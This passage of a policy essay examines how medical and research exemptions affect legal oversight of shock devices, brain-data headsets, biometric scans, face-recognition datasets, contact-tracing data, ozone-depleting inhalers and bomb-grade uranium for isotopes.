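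No other facility in the country uses shocks for this purpose, according to the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit in *Judge Rotenberg Educational Center, Inc. v. United States Food and Drug Administration* (2021). In early 2020 the Rotenberg center had court approval to use the device on 54 people, its director told WGBH for *FDA misses its deadline to ban shocks at Canton school for students* (2020).

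The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates American medical devices, banned the treatment in March 2020. The FDA's *Banned Devices; Electrical Stimulation Devices for Self-Injurious or Aggressive Behavior* (2020) covered devices already in use as well as new ones. The agency had found risks of burns, tissue damage, depression and post-traumatic stress disorder. It accepted that some people stop hurting themselves as soon as they receive a shock, but found no good evidence that the effect lasts.

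The ban applied only to devices intended to treat self-injury and aggression. Doctors also use skin shocks to help people quit smoking, and the FDA did not ban that use. A smoker usually controls the device, can switch it off, and can tell a doctor if something is wrong, while many of the center's patients can do none of these things. This was the first time the FDA had tried to ban a device for one use while allowing others, according to FDLI's legal analysis *Judge Rotenberg Educational Center v. U.S. Food and Drug Administration* (2022).

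### The exemption for the practice of medicine

The center and parents and guardians of its patients sued. Their case relied on an exemption that Congress wrote in 1997 to keep the FDA out of doctors' decisions. Under it, nothing in the main American law on drugs and devices may "limit or interfere with" a practitioner's authority to prescribe "any legally marketed device" for any condition. The provision protects off-label use, in which a doctor uses an approved product for an unapproved purpose.

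In July 2021 two of the three judges sided with the center. They reasoned that shock devices were "legally marketed" because they were still legal for smokers. Practitioners could therefore use them for any condition, the judges held, and a ban on one use took away that choice. This meant the FDA could ban a device for every purpose or for none. The judges added that states have traditionally regulated medicine, and that Congress would have to be explicit if it wanted a federal agency to regulate it.

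Chief Judge Srinivasan dissented. He thought a device could be legally marketed for one purpose and not for another, and pointed out that the FDA already regulated devices this way. A cranial electrotherapy stimulator, which sends current through the head, had to pass the FDA's most rigorous approval process if its maker intended it for depression, but not if it was for insomnia or anxiety. He also asked why Congress would force the agency to choose between banning a valuable use and tolerating a dangerous one.

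The majority's ruling meant that one accepted use of a device protected all the others, even though the people treating smokers had no connection with the center. The FDA could still have banned the device completely, but then smokers would have lost a treatment whose risks the agency considered acceptable. The majority did not decide whether the shocks worked or whether the FDA had judged their risks correctly.

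### The arguments over the treatment

The center says it uses the device only when everything else has failed and patients are "at risk of grievous bodily harm, or even death, without it". In a statement quoted in Disability Scoop's *Court Won’t Reconsider FDA Ban On Shock Devices For Those With Disabilities* (2021), it said the treatment lets people learn, live in the community and enjoy family visits without being restrained physically or with drugs. The parents and guardians who sued argued alongside the center that medical practitioners should decide which patients need a device. The center also complained that FDA officials had refused to visit or meet affected parents, according to Disability Scoop's *FDA Bans Devices Used To Shock Those With Developmental Disabilities*.

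Opponents of electric shock devices reject the medical label. In comments that Disability Rights California supported, advocacy groups wrote that shocking people in response to their behaviour "is not 'treatment'". Susan Mizner of the ACLU, an American civil liberties group, compared the devices to cattle prods. United Nations officials have called the practice a form of torture, according to Medical News' *As FDA misses deadline on electric shock ban, disability advocates speak out* (2026).

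The families' best argument is that without the shocks, a patient would spend the day tied down or heavily sedated. If so, that harm must be weighed against the harm from the shocks. But the FDA found that other treatments generally succeed, even in some of the hardest cases. Therapists work out what triggers the behaviour and plan around it, sometimes adding medication. The FDA's *Proposal To Ban Electrical Stimulation Devices for Self-Injurious or Aggressive Behavior* (2024) also warned that harm from the shocks is probably underreported, because many patients have trouble communicating and some may not connect a symptom with the device.

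The evidence that the treatment works comes largely from the people who provide it. The FDA found five new research studies for its 2024 proposal, and the center's staff had written or co-written four of them. These seemed to rest mostly on patient records that the agency had already examined and found weak. Independent evidence is hard to get because only one facility uses the device.

In 2018 a Massachusetts judge found no professional consensus on whether the shocks were part of the standard of care. The state's highest court upheld that finding in 2023, but considered only the evidence the judge had seen, all of it from 2016 or earlier. The FDA replied that a ban does not depend on consensus, because the law requires it to compare a device's risks and benefits with those of the alternatives.

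### Congress changes the wording

In 2022 Congress overrode the appeals court's reading of the law. The amended law lets the FDA ban a device for some uses but not others, and the device no longer counts as "legally marketed" for the banned uses. Doctors can still prescribe devices off-label for uses the FDA has not specifically banned.

The FDA proposed the ban again in March 2024. It estimated that around 50 people then had treatment plans that included, or might include, the device, according to RAPS's *FDA tries again to ban electroshock devices*. The agency missed its own deadline of the end of May 2026 for a decision. A later federal agenda postponed the decision again, according to Filter's *White House Releases Long-Overdue Federal Rulemaking Agenda*. News coverage showed no sign of a final ban by early December 2026, more than ten years after the FDA first proposed one.

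Better wording therefore solved the legal problem but has not yet changed what happens to patients. The medical exemption is no longer an obstacle, so it does not explain the delay since 2022.

The proposed ban has its own research exemption. Scientists could still study the devices in clinical trials if they met the FDA's requirements, including approval by an ethics board, protections for participants and disclosure of the researchers' financial interests. Because of these requirements, the center could not continue its treatment just by calling it a study.

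### *Girardi v. Emotiv*

In Chile, a company gave research as its reason for keeping people's brain data. Emotiv, based in San Francisco, sells a wireless headset called Insight that records electrical activity in the brain. Guido Girardi, a former senator, bought one and received it in March 2022. He had helped initiate a 2021 amendment to Chile's constitution that requires the law to protect brain activity and the information from it.

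Girardi used the free version of the software, which stored his recordings in Emotiv's cloud but did not let him export them. He objected that the company kept users' brain data for "scientific and historical research" even after they closed their accounts. He also said Emotiv had used his data to train an algorithm without his express consent, according to Context, the Thomson Reuters Foundation's news site.

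Emotiv had several defences, which the Supreme Court of Chile (2023) set out in its judgment:

- The headset was for field research and for people who wanted to measure themselves, and Emotiv did not sell it as a medical device.
- Girardi had expressly accepted the terms, and had never asked the company to delete his data.
- The research data was anonymous, encrypted and stored separately from personal details, so it counted as statistical data, which Chile's privacy law does not cover.

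The Santiago appeals court rejected Girardi's claim. It considered the risks hypothetical and noted that he had consented to the terms, according to the legal scholar Bravo (2024).

The Supreme Court reversed that decision in August 2023. It held that the first question was whether Girardi had agreed to scientific research, which the argument about anonymous data did not address. Chile's law on research with human beings requires prior, express, free and informed consent. The participant must know the study's purpose and risks, and the participant, the study's director and the head of the institution must all sign a record. The judges held that accepting a company's terms as a customer was not enough and required specific consent that stated the purpose of the research.

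The court ordered Emotiv to delete Girardi's data. It also told the customs service and the public health institute to examine the headset, because it lacked an import certificate and the health authorities had not evaluated it. The deletion order covered only Girardi's data, so it did not settle what should happen to other customers' recordings.

Bravo criticised the court for changing the rules that applied to the headset. Two health authorities had said that Emotiv could sell it without their authorisation, as a personal item comparable to a smartwatch. In his view, the court treated it as a device for biomedical research without showing that the experts had made a clear error, and did so in an emergency procedure meant to protect individual rights.

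His objection is stronger for the sale of the headset than for the use of the data. Emotiv itself had described its purpose as research. If a company cites research as its reason for keeping data after a customer leaves, it seems fair to ask whether the company followed the rules for research. Cornejo-Plaza et al. (2024) also point out in their analysis of the ruling that anonymised brain data can become personal again, which makes anonymity a weaker safeguard than it sounds.

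In 2024 the public health institute completed the court-ordered review and concluded that the headset was not a medical device, because Emotiv offered it for research and personal use and not for diagnosis or treatment. The institute therefore had no ordinary authority over the product, according to Stanford Law School's *Even Chile’s Neurorights Leave Inferred Mental Data in a Gray Zone*. The article also raises the question of who supervises the scores and profiles that software derives from brain signals. A bill with more detailed rules had passed Chile's Senate and was before the lower house in April 2026.

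### Exemptions in laws on brain data

Colorado was the first American state to list neural data as sensitive information in a privacy law, according to Browning's *On the Same Wavelength* (2025). California then did the same. Californians can ask a company what data it holds about them, have that data deleted and restrict its sharing, according to Tech Policy Press' *Neural Data and Consumer Privacy*.

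Both states' privacy laws exempt patient records that federal medical privacy rules already protect, as well as data from research that follows recognised rules for human participants. A hospital's brain recordings can therefore fall outside the state law but still be covered by the federal rules. A headset company that writes "research" in its terms of service gets the research exemption only if it also meets the conditions, which typically include ethics review and informed consent. The Chilean court required something similar of Emotiv, but the American exemptions state the conditions in advance.

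These laws govern information, so they do little about devices that act on the brain. Yaeger (2026) considers the Colorado and California laws inadequate against mental manipulation and examines a Minnesota bill that would address it directly. The bill could face constitutional free-speech objections and might conflict with federal law.

UNESCO, the United Nations' educational and scientific organisation, took a broader approach in its recommendation on neurotechnology, which member states adopted in November 2025. The non-binding recommendation advises against non-therapeutic use on children and young people. This is a purpose test, so much depends on who decides what is therapeutic. The Rotenberg center, which serves children as well as adults, calls its shocks treatment, but its opponents say they are not. A government that used the word "therapeutic" in a ban would also have to say who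 settles such disputes, as would one that allowed emotion recognition at work for medical reasons.

### The same device under different rules

In each of these cases, the stated purpose determined which rules applied, although the equipment could stay the same:

| Device | Stated use | Legal treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Skin-shock device | Giving up smoking | Legal in the United States, with special controls |
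| Skin-shock device | Stopping self-injury or aggression | Still legal, but the FDA has proposed a ban |
| Cranial electrotherapy stimulator | Insomnia or anxiety | No full premarket approval needed, as of 2021 |
| Cranial electrotherapy stimulator | Depression | Full premarket approval needed, as of 2021 |
| Emotiv Insight headset | Research and personal use | Not a medical device in Chile |

The label often does not control how a device is used after the sale, because the approval process limits what the company may claim much more than what a doctor may do. If a company sells a stimulator for insomnia and a doctor prescribes it for depression, the 1997 exemption protects the doctor, even though the company has never had to show that the device works for depression. The 2022 amendment changes this only if the FDA bans that particular use.

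There are good reasons for this freedom. Doctors may learn of a new use long before a company seeks approval for it, and some conditions are too rare to justify the cost of an application. A rule that confined every device to its label would stop helpful treatments along with harmful ones. But if drafters rely on a medical label to limit a technology, it will probably spread to other uses, even if everyone involved is honest.

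### When medical regulation adds protection

Medical and research rules also protected people in these cases. The FDA could act against the Rotenberg center's device only because it was a medical device, which American law defines partly by its intended use in diagnosing, treating or preventing disease or other conditions. If the center had described the shocks purely as discipline, the agency might have had no authority over them, and opponents would have had to rely on other laws, such as those against abuse. The FDA also used the center's own treatment records in its findings about harm.

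Massachusetts added checks that most medical treatments do not face. Health care practitioners must certify that other treatments have not worked and that there is no medical reason against using shocks. Other professionals and a human rights committee must then approve the plan, and a state court must find it appropriate for the patient, so the center cannot approve its own exemption. These requirements come from state rules and a 1987 settlement between the center and the state. At any given time, the center used the device on only about a fifth of its patients.

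Such checks address the complaint about self-approval but not the disagreement over the treatment. A judge who reviews one patient's plan decides whether shocks suit that patient. The FDA considered everyone with these behaviours and concluded that the device was too dangerous for any of them. Judges can therefore follow a careful procedure and keep approving a use that a regulator looking at all the evidence would forbid.

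In Chile, Emotiv's decision to describe its use of the data as research helped Girardi more than it helped the company. The medical rules did not apply to the headset, and Emotiv argued that the privacy law did not cover anonymous data. But the law on human research required specific consent, which Emotiv did not have, and a court was willing to enforce that requirement.

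## Do exempt data and tools stay in exempt use? Surveillance

In Chile, Emotiv's research label brought the company under stricter consent rules. Surveillance, however, offers examples of two ways people can lose protection. A company can use a medical or research label to avoid one law without coming under another, and data gathered for health or research can later reach companies and police who want it for something else.

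### The health care exclusion in Illinois

The Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 covers fingerprints, voiceprints, eye scans and scans of the hand or face. A private company must tell people it is collecting this data, get their written consent and have a written policy on how long it keeps the data. People can sue even if the violation caused them no other harm, and can win $1,000 to $5,000 per violation, according to the law firm Sidley's *In a Win for Defendants, Illinois Supreme Court Holds That Health Care* (2023).

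The Act's definition of biometric data excludes information "captured from a patient in a health care setting". It also excludes data that an organisation gathers or keeps to treat people, handle payment or run its health care operations "under" HIPAA, the federal health privacy law of 1996. A company whose data is excluded has none of the Act's duties towards the people it scans.

In *Mosby v. Ingalls Memorial Hospital*, nurses sued hospitals that made them scan their fingerprints to open medicine cabinets, saying the hospitals had not obtained proper consent. Many hospitals use these cabinets to prevent drug theft and abuse. The nurses' lawyer warned that a ruling for the hospitals would leave as much as 10% of the state's workforce with no biometric privacy, according to *State high court finds medical personnel exemption to biometric information privacy law* (Meisel, 2023).

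The Illinois Supreme Court ruled unanimously for the hospitals in November 2023. It relied on the word "or" between the two parts of the exclusion. The first part covers information that comes from a patient, and the second covers information used for certain purposes, whoever it comes from. The second part can therefore include a nurse's fingerprint if the hospital uses it to give patients their medicine. The court added that it was not creating a "broad, categorical exclusion" for health care workers.

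The ruling is fairly easy to defend. If both parts covered only patients, the second would largely repeat the first, and controlling who takes drugs from a cabinet is a normal part of treating people. But the hospitals could have asked for written consent and kept the cabinets, which the nurses were not asking them to give up.

Employers then tried to apply the exclusion to staff time clocks. A nursing home argued that its hand-scanning clock served health care operations because the home had to send its payroll records to health regulators. One county judge had already accepted a claim that such clocks were exempt, but an appeals court revived the lawsuits in April 2025 because the employer's evidence was too weak, according to Bloomberg Law's *Biometric Privacy Class Action Cases Revived by Illinois Court* (2025).

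The nursing home lost on 31 August 2026, so the limit that the Supreme Court had set in *Mosby* held. *Townsend v. Estates of Hyde Park* (LAW.co, 2026) explains that federal rules count an activity as a health care operation only if it relates to the functions that make an organisation a health care provider. When the federal government introduced that condition in 2000, it named payroll as a support function that did not qualify. The judges also found it hard to imagine which scans of health care workers would still be covered if payroll scans were exempt.

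### Sunglasses as medical care

Shops that sell glasses online have stretched the first part of the exclusion much further. Delma Warmack-Stillwell used a tool on Christian Dior's website that scanned her face through her webcam and showed her how sunglasses would look on her. She said the scan was kept on another company's server, and possibly on Dior's, for an unknown length of time. She sued Dior for collecting it without her informed consent.

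In *Warmack v. Christian Dior, Inc* (2023), Judge Elaine Bucklo of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois dismissed the case because she found that Warmack-Stillwell was a patient in a health care setting. The Act does not define these words, so Bucklo used a dictionary, which defines a patient as someone "awaiting or under medical care and treatment". She reasoned that a person trying on sunglasses is waiting for medical care, because sunglasses protect the eyes and the FDA classifies them as medical devices, in its lowest-risk class. The website counted as a setting because the dictionary defines that word as the time, place and circumstances in which something happens.

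Bucklo contrasted the case with lawsuits by people who sold their blood plasma. Other judges had held that those people were not patients because they went to the plasma centre for money, not for their health. On this reading, people shopping for designer sunglasses lose biometric privacy rights that plasma sellers keep.

There is still a serious argument for the ruling. Two earlier federal decisions on try-on tools had reached the same result, and sunglasses do protect eyesight. Bucklo also wanted a test that did not depend on each shopper's motives. Otherwise, the same scan would be legal for a customer worried about sunlight and illegal for one who wanted to look good, and the shop could not tell them apart. The judges in the whaling case avoided relying on hidden motives for similar reasons.

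But a court can ignore shoppers' motives and still ask what the scan is for. In *Marino v. Gunnar Optiks LLC* (2024), the Illinois Appellate Court rejected the federal reading and held that a patient is someone awaiting or receiving care from a medical professional. It noted that the FDA's lowest-risk class includes bandages, bedpans and toothbrushes, and did not accept that buying one of these makes a person a patient. Justice Mary Mikva, who wrote the opinion, had been the only appellate judge to side with the hospitals in *Mosby*, and the Supreme Court later adopted her view. She relied on the exclusion's wording in both cases, reading its second part broadly in *Mosby* and its first part narrowly in *Marino*.

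Gunnar, which sells glasses that it says relieve eye strain from screens, then relied on the second part of the exclusion in a federal lawsuit and won at first. The federal appeals court for the region overturned that decision on 10 July 2026. According to the opinion in FindLaw's *Clements v. Gunnar Optiks, LLC*, the judges saw three problems:

- The lower court had taken Gunnar's word that the glasses relieve eye strain.
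- The scans showed customers how the glasses would look, which "seems to be aesthetic, not medical".
- The exclusion refers to health care "under" HIPAA, which implies that an exempt company must comply with HIPAA's own rules on consent and confidentiality.

The third point does the most to fix the exclusion. Leaving a hospital's patient data out of the state law does little harm if federal law already protects it. But a sunglasses shop that has never followed HIPAA would be bound by neither law if the exclusion covered it. The judges did not settle any of these points and sent the case back for evidence, so Gunnar may still show that its scans help prescription glasses fit.

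For several years, federal judges accepted these shops' legal argument about a broad clause, so none of the shops had to pretend to be a clinic. The rulings do not show that anyone used the scans to track people, but where the exclusion applied, customers lost their right under the Act to be asked first.

### Face photographs collected for research

Research data can spread further than a shop's scans because researchers publish it for others to use. In June 2014 Yahoo released a collection of about 100 million photos and videos from its photo-sharing site Flickr to help academics compete with companies that had more data. It did not notify the people who had uploaded them. Yahoo distributed links instead of the pictures, so that a user who deleted a photo would also remove it from the collection.

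The safeguard failed when other researchers downloaded the pictures and passed on copies. In 2015 a team at the University of Washington used the pictures to build MegaFace, a set of faces for training and testing face recognition. According to *How Photos of Your Kids Are Powering Surveillance Technology*, a New York Times investigation reposted by IGPA, a University of Illinois institute, the team valued the many photos of children because face recognition works poorly on children. In 2016 Microsoft published a larger collection, MS-Celeb-1M.

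| | MegaFace | MS-Celeb-1M |
|---|---|---|
| Publisher | University of Washington, 2015 | Microsoft, 2016 |
| Size | About 4.75 million faces of 672,000 people | About 10 million images of nearly 100,000 people |
| Stated terms | Non-commercial research and education | Non-commercial research |
| Users include | Google, Tencent, SenseTime, NtechLab | IBM, Alibaba, SenseTime, Megvii |
| Withdrawn | June 2020 | 2019 |

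The University of Washington's terms let employees of for-profit companies sign up for MegaFace if they agreed, on their employer's behalf, to use the photos only for non-commercial research. Harvey (2021), an artist who tracks face data sets, found in *MegaFace* that 69% of the photos carried licences that prohibited commercial use. Harvey also found requests to download the data set from Europol, the Turkish police and the head of Clearview AI, which sells face recognition to police. The New York Times asked for access in 2019 and got it within a minute.

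Some of MegaFace's users sold surveillance systems. Clients have used SenseTime's technology to monitor Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority in China, and NtechLab's technology to identify strangers on the Russian subway. SenseTime said its researchers had used MegaFace only for academic purposes. NtechLab said it had deleted the photos after a 2015–16 competition run by the university and had never trained its main algorithm on them.

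These answers are hard to check, because a finished face recognition model does not contain the photographs its developers used. A company can also benefit from the data without training a product on it. If its engineers test ten designs on MegaFace and sell the best one, the photos have helped to build a commercial product. Companies also advertised their scores on the MegaFace test. Download requests and published papers show that surveillance companies and police wanted the data, but do not prove that a particular camera system depends on it.

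The route from research to surveillance is clearer for MS-Celeb-1M. Researchers who cited it included staff of SenseTime and Megvii, which both supplied equipment to officials in Xinjiang, the Chinese region where most Uyghurs live. Harvey (2021) reports in *MS-Celeb-1M (MS1M)* that researchers linked to Microsoft also used the images in a joint paper with researchers from a Chinese military university. The "celebrities" in the set included 798 journalists, some of them critics of surveillance.

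Microsoft took the data set down in 2019, after the Financial Times reported on how companies used it. Microsoft said the research challenge was over, according to the newspaper's follow-up, published in The Irish Times as *Microsoft quietly deletes largest public face recognition data set*. Copies were already circulating, and by 10 June people had downloaded one 44 times from a file-sharing site that imposed no restrictions. Harvey found that Microsoft's own researchers used the images again in a paper that November.

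No court appears to have decided whether these uses were lawful. A company that tested a model for a scientific paper may have kept to the licence, while one that used the data to improve a product probably broke it. Between 6,000 and 13,000 people in MegaFace may have lived in Illinois, and lawyers there thought that companies which scanned their faces without consent could owe more than a billion dollars in total under the state's privacy law. The university replied that all uses of the photos were lawful and that the Illinois law applies only to private entities.

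Clear liability did change what companies offered. In 2018 Google released a feature that matched people's selfies to famous paintings, but not in Illinois or Texas, which both have biometric privacy laws. Its Nest cameras can recognise familiar faces elsewhere, but not in Illinois. Facebook agreed to a $650 million settlement in 2020, Meisel reported. A law that sets a clear duty and lets people sue can therefore limit surveillance even when the technology is easy to copy. The licence for a research data set gave the people in the photographs no comparable way to enforce it.

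### Contact tracing and the police in Singapore

Governments can also change what health data is used for through their own powers. In March 2020 Singapore launched TraceTogether, a phone app that used Bluetooth to record which users had been close to one another, so that health officials could find people exposed to COVID-19. That June the minister responsible, Vivian Balakrishnan, said the data was purely for contact tracing.

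In January 2021 another minister told Parliament that police could demand the data under the Criminal Procedure Code, the general law on criminal investigations. Balakrishnan then confirmed that they had already done so in a murder case, and said he had not been thinking of the code when he gave his assurance. By then, nearly 80% of residents had joined the programme.

The police acted legally. They already had the power to demand evidence before the app existed, and a minister's statement could not remove it. Parliament responded the next month with a law that restricts contact tracing data to its original purpose but lets police use it to investigate seven categories of serious crime, including murder, terrorism, kidnapping and rape. Officials who misuse the data can face up to two years in prison.

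The new law gave people more legal protection, since police could previously seek the data for a much wider range of offences. But it also wrote into law a use that the government had told people to rule out. Contact tracing needs most people to take part, and some will refuse if they expect the police to see the results, though the law's defenders could reasonably ask why police should ignore evidence that might identify a murderer.

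Australia made the opposite choice. In May 2020, within weeks of launching a similar app called COVIDSafe, it made it a crime, punishable by up to five years in prison, to use the data for almost anything except contact tracing. The law applied to police and overrode other laws that might have given them access. A review of the first six months found that intelligence agencies had picked up some of the data incidentally, but found no evidence that they had used it. The limit held, but it was not tested hard, because the app found few contacts and its data may not have been worth much to investigators.

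### Health checks in Xinjiang

The campaign group Human Rights Watch reported in December 2017 that the authorities in Xinjiang were collecting DNA samples, fingerprints, eye scans and blood types from residents aged 12 to 65. Under official guidelines it had obtained, local officials and police were to take the fingerprints and eye scans, while health workers were to collect the DNA and blood types during free medical examinations and pass them to the police. State media reported that nearly 19 million people were examined in 2017. The examinations were officially voluntary, but one resident described pressure to attend.

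The regional government later denied collecting DNA during the medical checks, The New York Times reported in 2019. The guidelines are strong evidence of what officials planned, but they do not show how many samples clinics sent to the police.

If the clinics followed the guidelines, this was closer to a pretext than to leakage in the usual sense, because the police were meant to receive the samples from the start. The pretext was only partial, since many people presumably did get a useful medical examination. The Soviet vaccine institutes had also provided cover by doing real medical work. A rule against reusing health data would not have helped much, because the government that ordered the collection would have had to enforce it. People in Xinjiang also had no independent court where they could bring a claim like the one the nurses brought in Illinois.

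### Scientific research in EU data protection law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, starts from the principle that an organisation must collect personal data for a specific purpose and not reuse it in an incompatible way. Scientific research gets several exemptions:

- Further use of data for research counts as compatible with the original purpose.
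- Researchers may keep data for longer than the original purpose requires.
- Researchers who got the data from someone else need not inform each person if that would take disproportionate effort.
- They can refuse to delete data if deletion would seriously impair the research.
- EU or national law may let them use sensitive data, such as health records, without consent.

In return, Article 89 requires safeguards, such as collecting no more data than necessary and replacing names with codes where the research allows it. Because these exceptions cover only some of the rules, research organisations must still follow the others, such as keeping the data secure, and regulators can still fine them.

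The exemptions also cover reusing data for research, but not reusing research data for other purposes. Suppose a hospital photographs patients' faces to diagnose genetic disorders. It can treat a later study of ageing as compatible with that purpose, although it still needs a legal basis for using sensitive data. A company that then wants to use the same photographs in a security product cannot rely on the research provisions and must justify the new use separately. Michael Veale, a technology policy researcher, raised this problem in The Irish Times. He doubted that Microsoft had a legal basis for distributing the faces in MS-Celeb-1M, particularly once companies were using them to build products.

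Police use falls largely under a separate EU directive, and the GDPR lets governments restrict people's rights for criminal investigations if the restriction is necessary and proportionate. A European country could therefore pass a law like Singapore's, but its courts could review whether the police needed the data.

The main weakness is that the GDPR's articles do not define scientific research. Under its preamble, the term should be read broadly to include technological development and privately funded work. In 2020 the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, suggested a narrower reading. The special rules would cover research that follows the field's methods and ethical standards and aims to increase society's knowledge rather than mainly serve private interests. That opinion does not bind companies or courts.

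In November 2025 the European Commission proposed adding a definition of scientific research to the GDPR. The research would have to add to scientific knowledge or apply existing knowledge in new ways, aim to benefit society's knowledge and well-being, and meet the ethical standards of its field. It could also serve a commercial interest. The proposal was in a different bill from the one that became the July 2026 amendments to the AI Act, so those amendments did not add the definition.

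A common definition would help universities that work across several countries and now face different national interpretations. It would also give regulators a reason to reject a company that claims to do research but has no scientific method or ethics review. It would do less to prevent the kind of leakage seen with MegaFace. A company could design a better face recognition model, publish an honest paper about it and sell the resulting product to a police force, and the first two steps might well meet every part of the definition. Regulators would still have to find out whether the photographs had helped to build the product, and the proposed definition gives them no new way to do so.

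## Can an exemption be closed? Asthma inhalers and medical isotopes

If exempt data and materials tend to spread, drafters have reason to want exemptions that end. Governments have closed two medical exemptions, one for the gas in asthma inhalers, which took about 20 years, and one for bomb-grade uranium used to make medical isotopes, which took about 30. These cases show that governments can end exemptions, which sceptics doubt because they think every exemption acquires users who want to keep it.

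### Essential uses under the Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 phases out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, including chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers once used widely in refrigerators and spray cans. Developed countries had to stop making CFCs for most purposes by 1996. Asthma inhalers used CFCs to push a measured dose of medicine into the lungs. Hundreds of millions of patients relied on these inhalers, and no CFC-free replacement was available in 1996, according to APCTT, a United Nations technology centre for Asia and the Pacific.

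Under the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Decision IV/25*, which governments adopted in 1992, a use is "essential" only if it meets two conditions. It must be necessary for health or safety, or critical for the functioning of society, and there must be no technically and economically feasible alternative that is acceptable for health and the environment. Hairspray fails the first condition, while a CFC inhaler meets it but fails the second once patients can get a CFC-free inhaler that works as well. Even for an essential use, a country could make or import new CFCs only if it had taken all economically feasible steps to use less, and if existing and recycled stocks were not enough.

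A government that wanted an exemption had to nominate the use at least nine months before the treaty members' yearly meeting. A technical panel then examined the quantity requested, how long the need would last, and what would make substitutes available sooner. It published its recommendations three months before the meeting, where the member governments decided together. The panel also had to identify earlier essential uses that no longer qualified. No government could approve its own CFC exemption the way Japan could issue its own whaling permits. Each exemption covered a stated amount, much like the caps on Schedule 1 chemicals.

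Use of CFCs in inhalers fell 97%, from a peak of about 10,000 tonnes in 1997 to about 300 tonnes in 2013, according to *Succes for the Replacement of CFCs by HFCs in Pharmaceutical Aerosols*, a page from the industry group EFCTC. The United States allotted its manufacturers 167 tonnes for 2007, according to the EPA's *Protection of Stratospheric Ozone*. Some governments narrowed the exemption one drug at a time. Austria, for example, declared that CFCs were no longer essential for salbutamol, a common asthma drug, or for ten similar drugs.

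The UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXVI/2*, on nominations for 2015, still applied the test from 1992. Inhalers had their last exemptions in 2015, and APCTT expected the remaining CFCs to disappear from inhalers in 2016.

Patients paid part of the cost. Companies held patents on the new inhalers, while some of the old ones were cheap generics. In the United States, CFC inhalers containing albuterol (the American name for salbutamol) went off the market at the end of 2008. Privately insured patients paid an average of about $14 per prescription in 2004, about $25 just after the change, and about $21 at the end of 2010. An alternative can therefore be "economically feasible" for a country and still cost some patients much more.

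The patents probably also made the exemption easier to close, since companies selling the new inhalers gained when the old ones left the market. The environmental gain was incomplete because the new inhalers mostly used a hydrofluorocarbon, which does not harm the ozone layer but is a powerful greenhouse gas.

### The fumigation exemption that stayed open

The same treaty restricts methyl bromide, a pesticide gas that damages the ozone layer, but allows two quite different exemptions. Farmers who have no workable alternative can get a "critical use" exemption if their government submits a nomination and technical experts review it. Developed countries had to end ordinary use in 2005, and many obtained critical-use exemptions at first. The UNEP Ozone Secretariat reported that only one country still had one by 2024.

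The other exemption covers fumigating traded goods, such as grain and timber, to kill pests before they cross a border. Governments must report how much gas they use under it, but they need not apply for permission or show that they lack an alternative, and the exemption has no end date. This use has stayed at very roughly 10,000 tonnes a year for two decades.

The comparison is not entirely fair, because border fumigation is harder to replace. The importing country has to accept the new treatment, and a single missed pest can do great damage to its farms. Heat works well on wooden pallets but can spoil fresh fruit. Still, the European Union stopped using methyl bromide for this purpose in 2010 and continued to trade. Under the treaty, exporters elsewhere who could switch have had little reason to do so.

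### Uranium for medical isotopes

Hospitals use technetium-99m, a radioactive substance, to produce images of the heart, bones and other organs. It comes from molybdenum-99, which most producers used to make by putting a small piece of highly enriched uranium, called a target, into a nuclear reactor. Uranium counts as highly enriched if at least 20% of it is uranium-235, the form that sustains a chain reaction. Terrorists who stole enough highly enriched uranium could try to build a bomb.

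Molybdenum-99 has a half-life of about 66 hours, so less than a fifth is left after a week and nobody can stockpile it. The United States used about half of the world's supply but had no producer of its own from 1989 to 2018.

In 1992 Congress restricted exports of highly enriched uranium through an amendment sponsored by Charles Schumer, then a member of the House of Representatives. The U.S. Code's *Further restrictions on exports* sets out three conditions for a licence to export it for use in a research reactor:

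- The reactor cannot use a less enriched fuel or target.
- The recipient promises to switch when it can.
- The United States is actively developing a substitute for that reactor.

A substitute does not count as usable if it would raise the reactor's total operating cost by a "large percentage".

These conditions gave producers a reason to cooperate, but the American government could not easily enforce them. Canada's isotope industry depended on American uranium, but American hospitals relied mainly on Canadian isotopes, so cutting off the uranium would have left many American patients without them.

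### The exemption Congress widened in 2005

Richard Burr of North Carolina first proposed looser rules for isotope producers in 2003, when he was in the House. In a coalition statement carried by the Carnegie Endowment (2003), opponents described the 1992 law as a way to reduce the risk of nuclear terrorism. Burr tried again in 2005, when he was a senator. In a Senate speech, *Energy Policy Act of 2005* (Burr, 2005), he argued that American patients depended entirely on imported isotopes made with highly enriched uranium. An earlier interruption in Canada had forced doctors to ration them. He said that the nuclear regulator had asked for a change and that several medical societies supported it. He also warned that researchers would have little reason to develop new uses for medical isotopes if Congress might cut off supply.

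Schumer, who had also moved to the Senate, and Jon Kyl, a Republican senator, replied that the 1992 restrictions had never impeded the supply of isotopes. Amlin wrote in *Hill Weakens Uranium Export Rules* that the Department of Energy's Argonne National Laboratory had found low-enriched uranium an acceptable replacement, but that some companies were reluctant to pay for the switch. Burr countered that Argentina was the only country making isotopes with low-enriched uranium and could not meet even its own needs.

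The Senate voted 52 to 46 to keep the 1992 rule, but negotiators from the two houses put Burr's version into the final bill, which President Bush signed in August 2005. It exempted uranium exports for isotope production in Belgium, Canada, France, Germany and the Netherlands from the three conditions. Instead, the recipient country had to confirm that the companies would use the uranium solely for medical isotopes. The reactor also had to run on low-enriched fuel or be under an agreement to convert to it when it could.

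*Weaker U.S. Export Controls on Bomb-Grade Uranium* (Kuperman, 2005) attributes the change to foreign isotope producers, their American lobbyists, sympathetic doctors and a few legislators. Kuperman had campaigned for the stricter rule, so this is an opponent's account, but it fits the sceptics' prediction that people who benefit from an exemption will work to widen it.

But the 2005 law also provided for its own reversal. It ordered an outside study of whether producers could do without highly enriched uranium, and it defined "feasible" in advance. The change would count as feasible if producers had demonstrated targets that worked in the main reactors, enough isotopes were available for American patients, and the average cost of production rose by less than 10%. The National Research Council's *Phasing Out Use of Radioactive Highly Enriched Uranium in Medical Isotopes Feasible* (2009) reported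 that ending use of the uranium was technically and economically feasible, although conversion would take several years.

### The 2012 cut-off

A supply crisis soon arose for a different reason. Canada's reactor shut down in May 2009, and the main Dutch reactor was due to close for several months of repairs in early 2010. According to the Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources' *Senate Report 111-120* (2010), the companies that relied on these reactors supplied 60% and 40% of American needs. Access to American uranium had not prevented the shortage, which weakened the argument that looser export rules kept patients safe.

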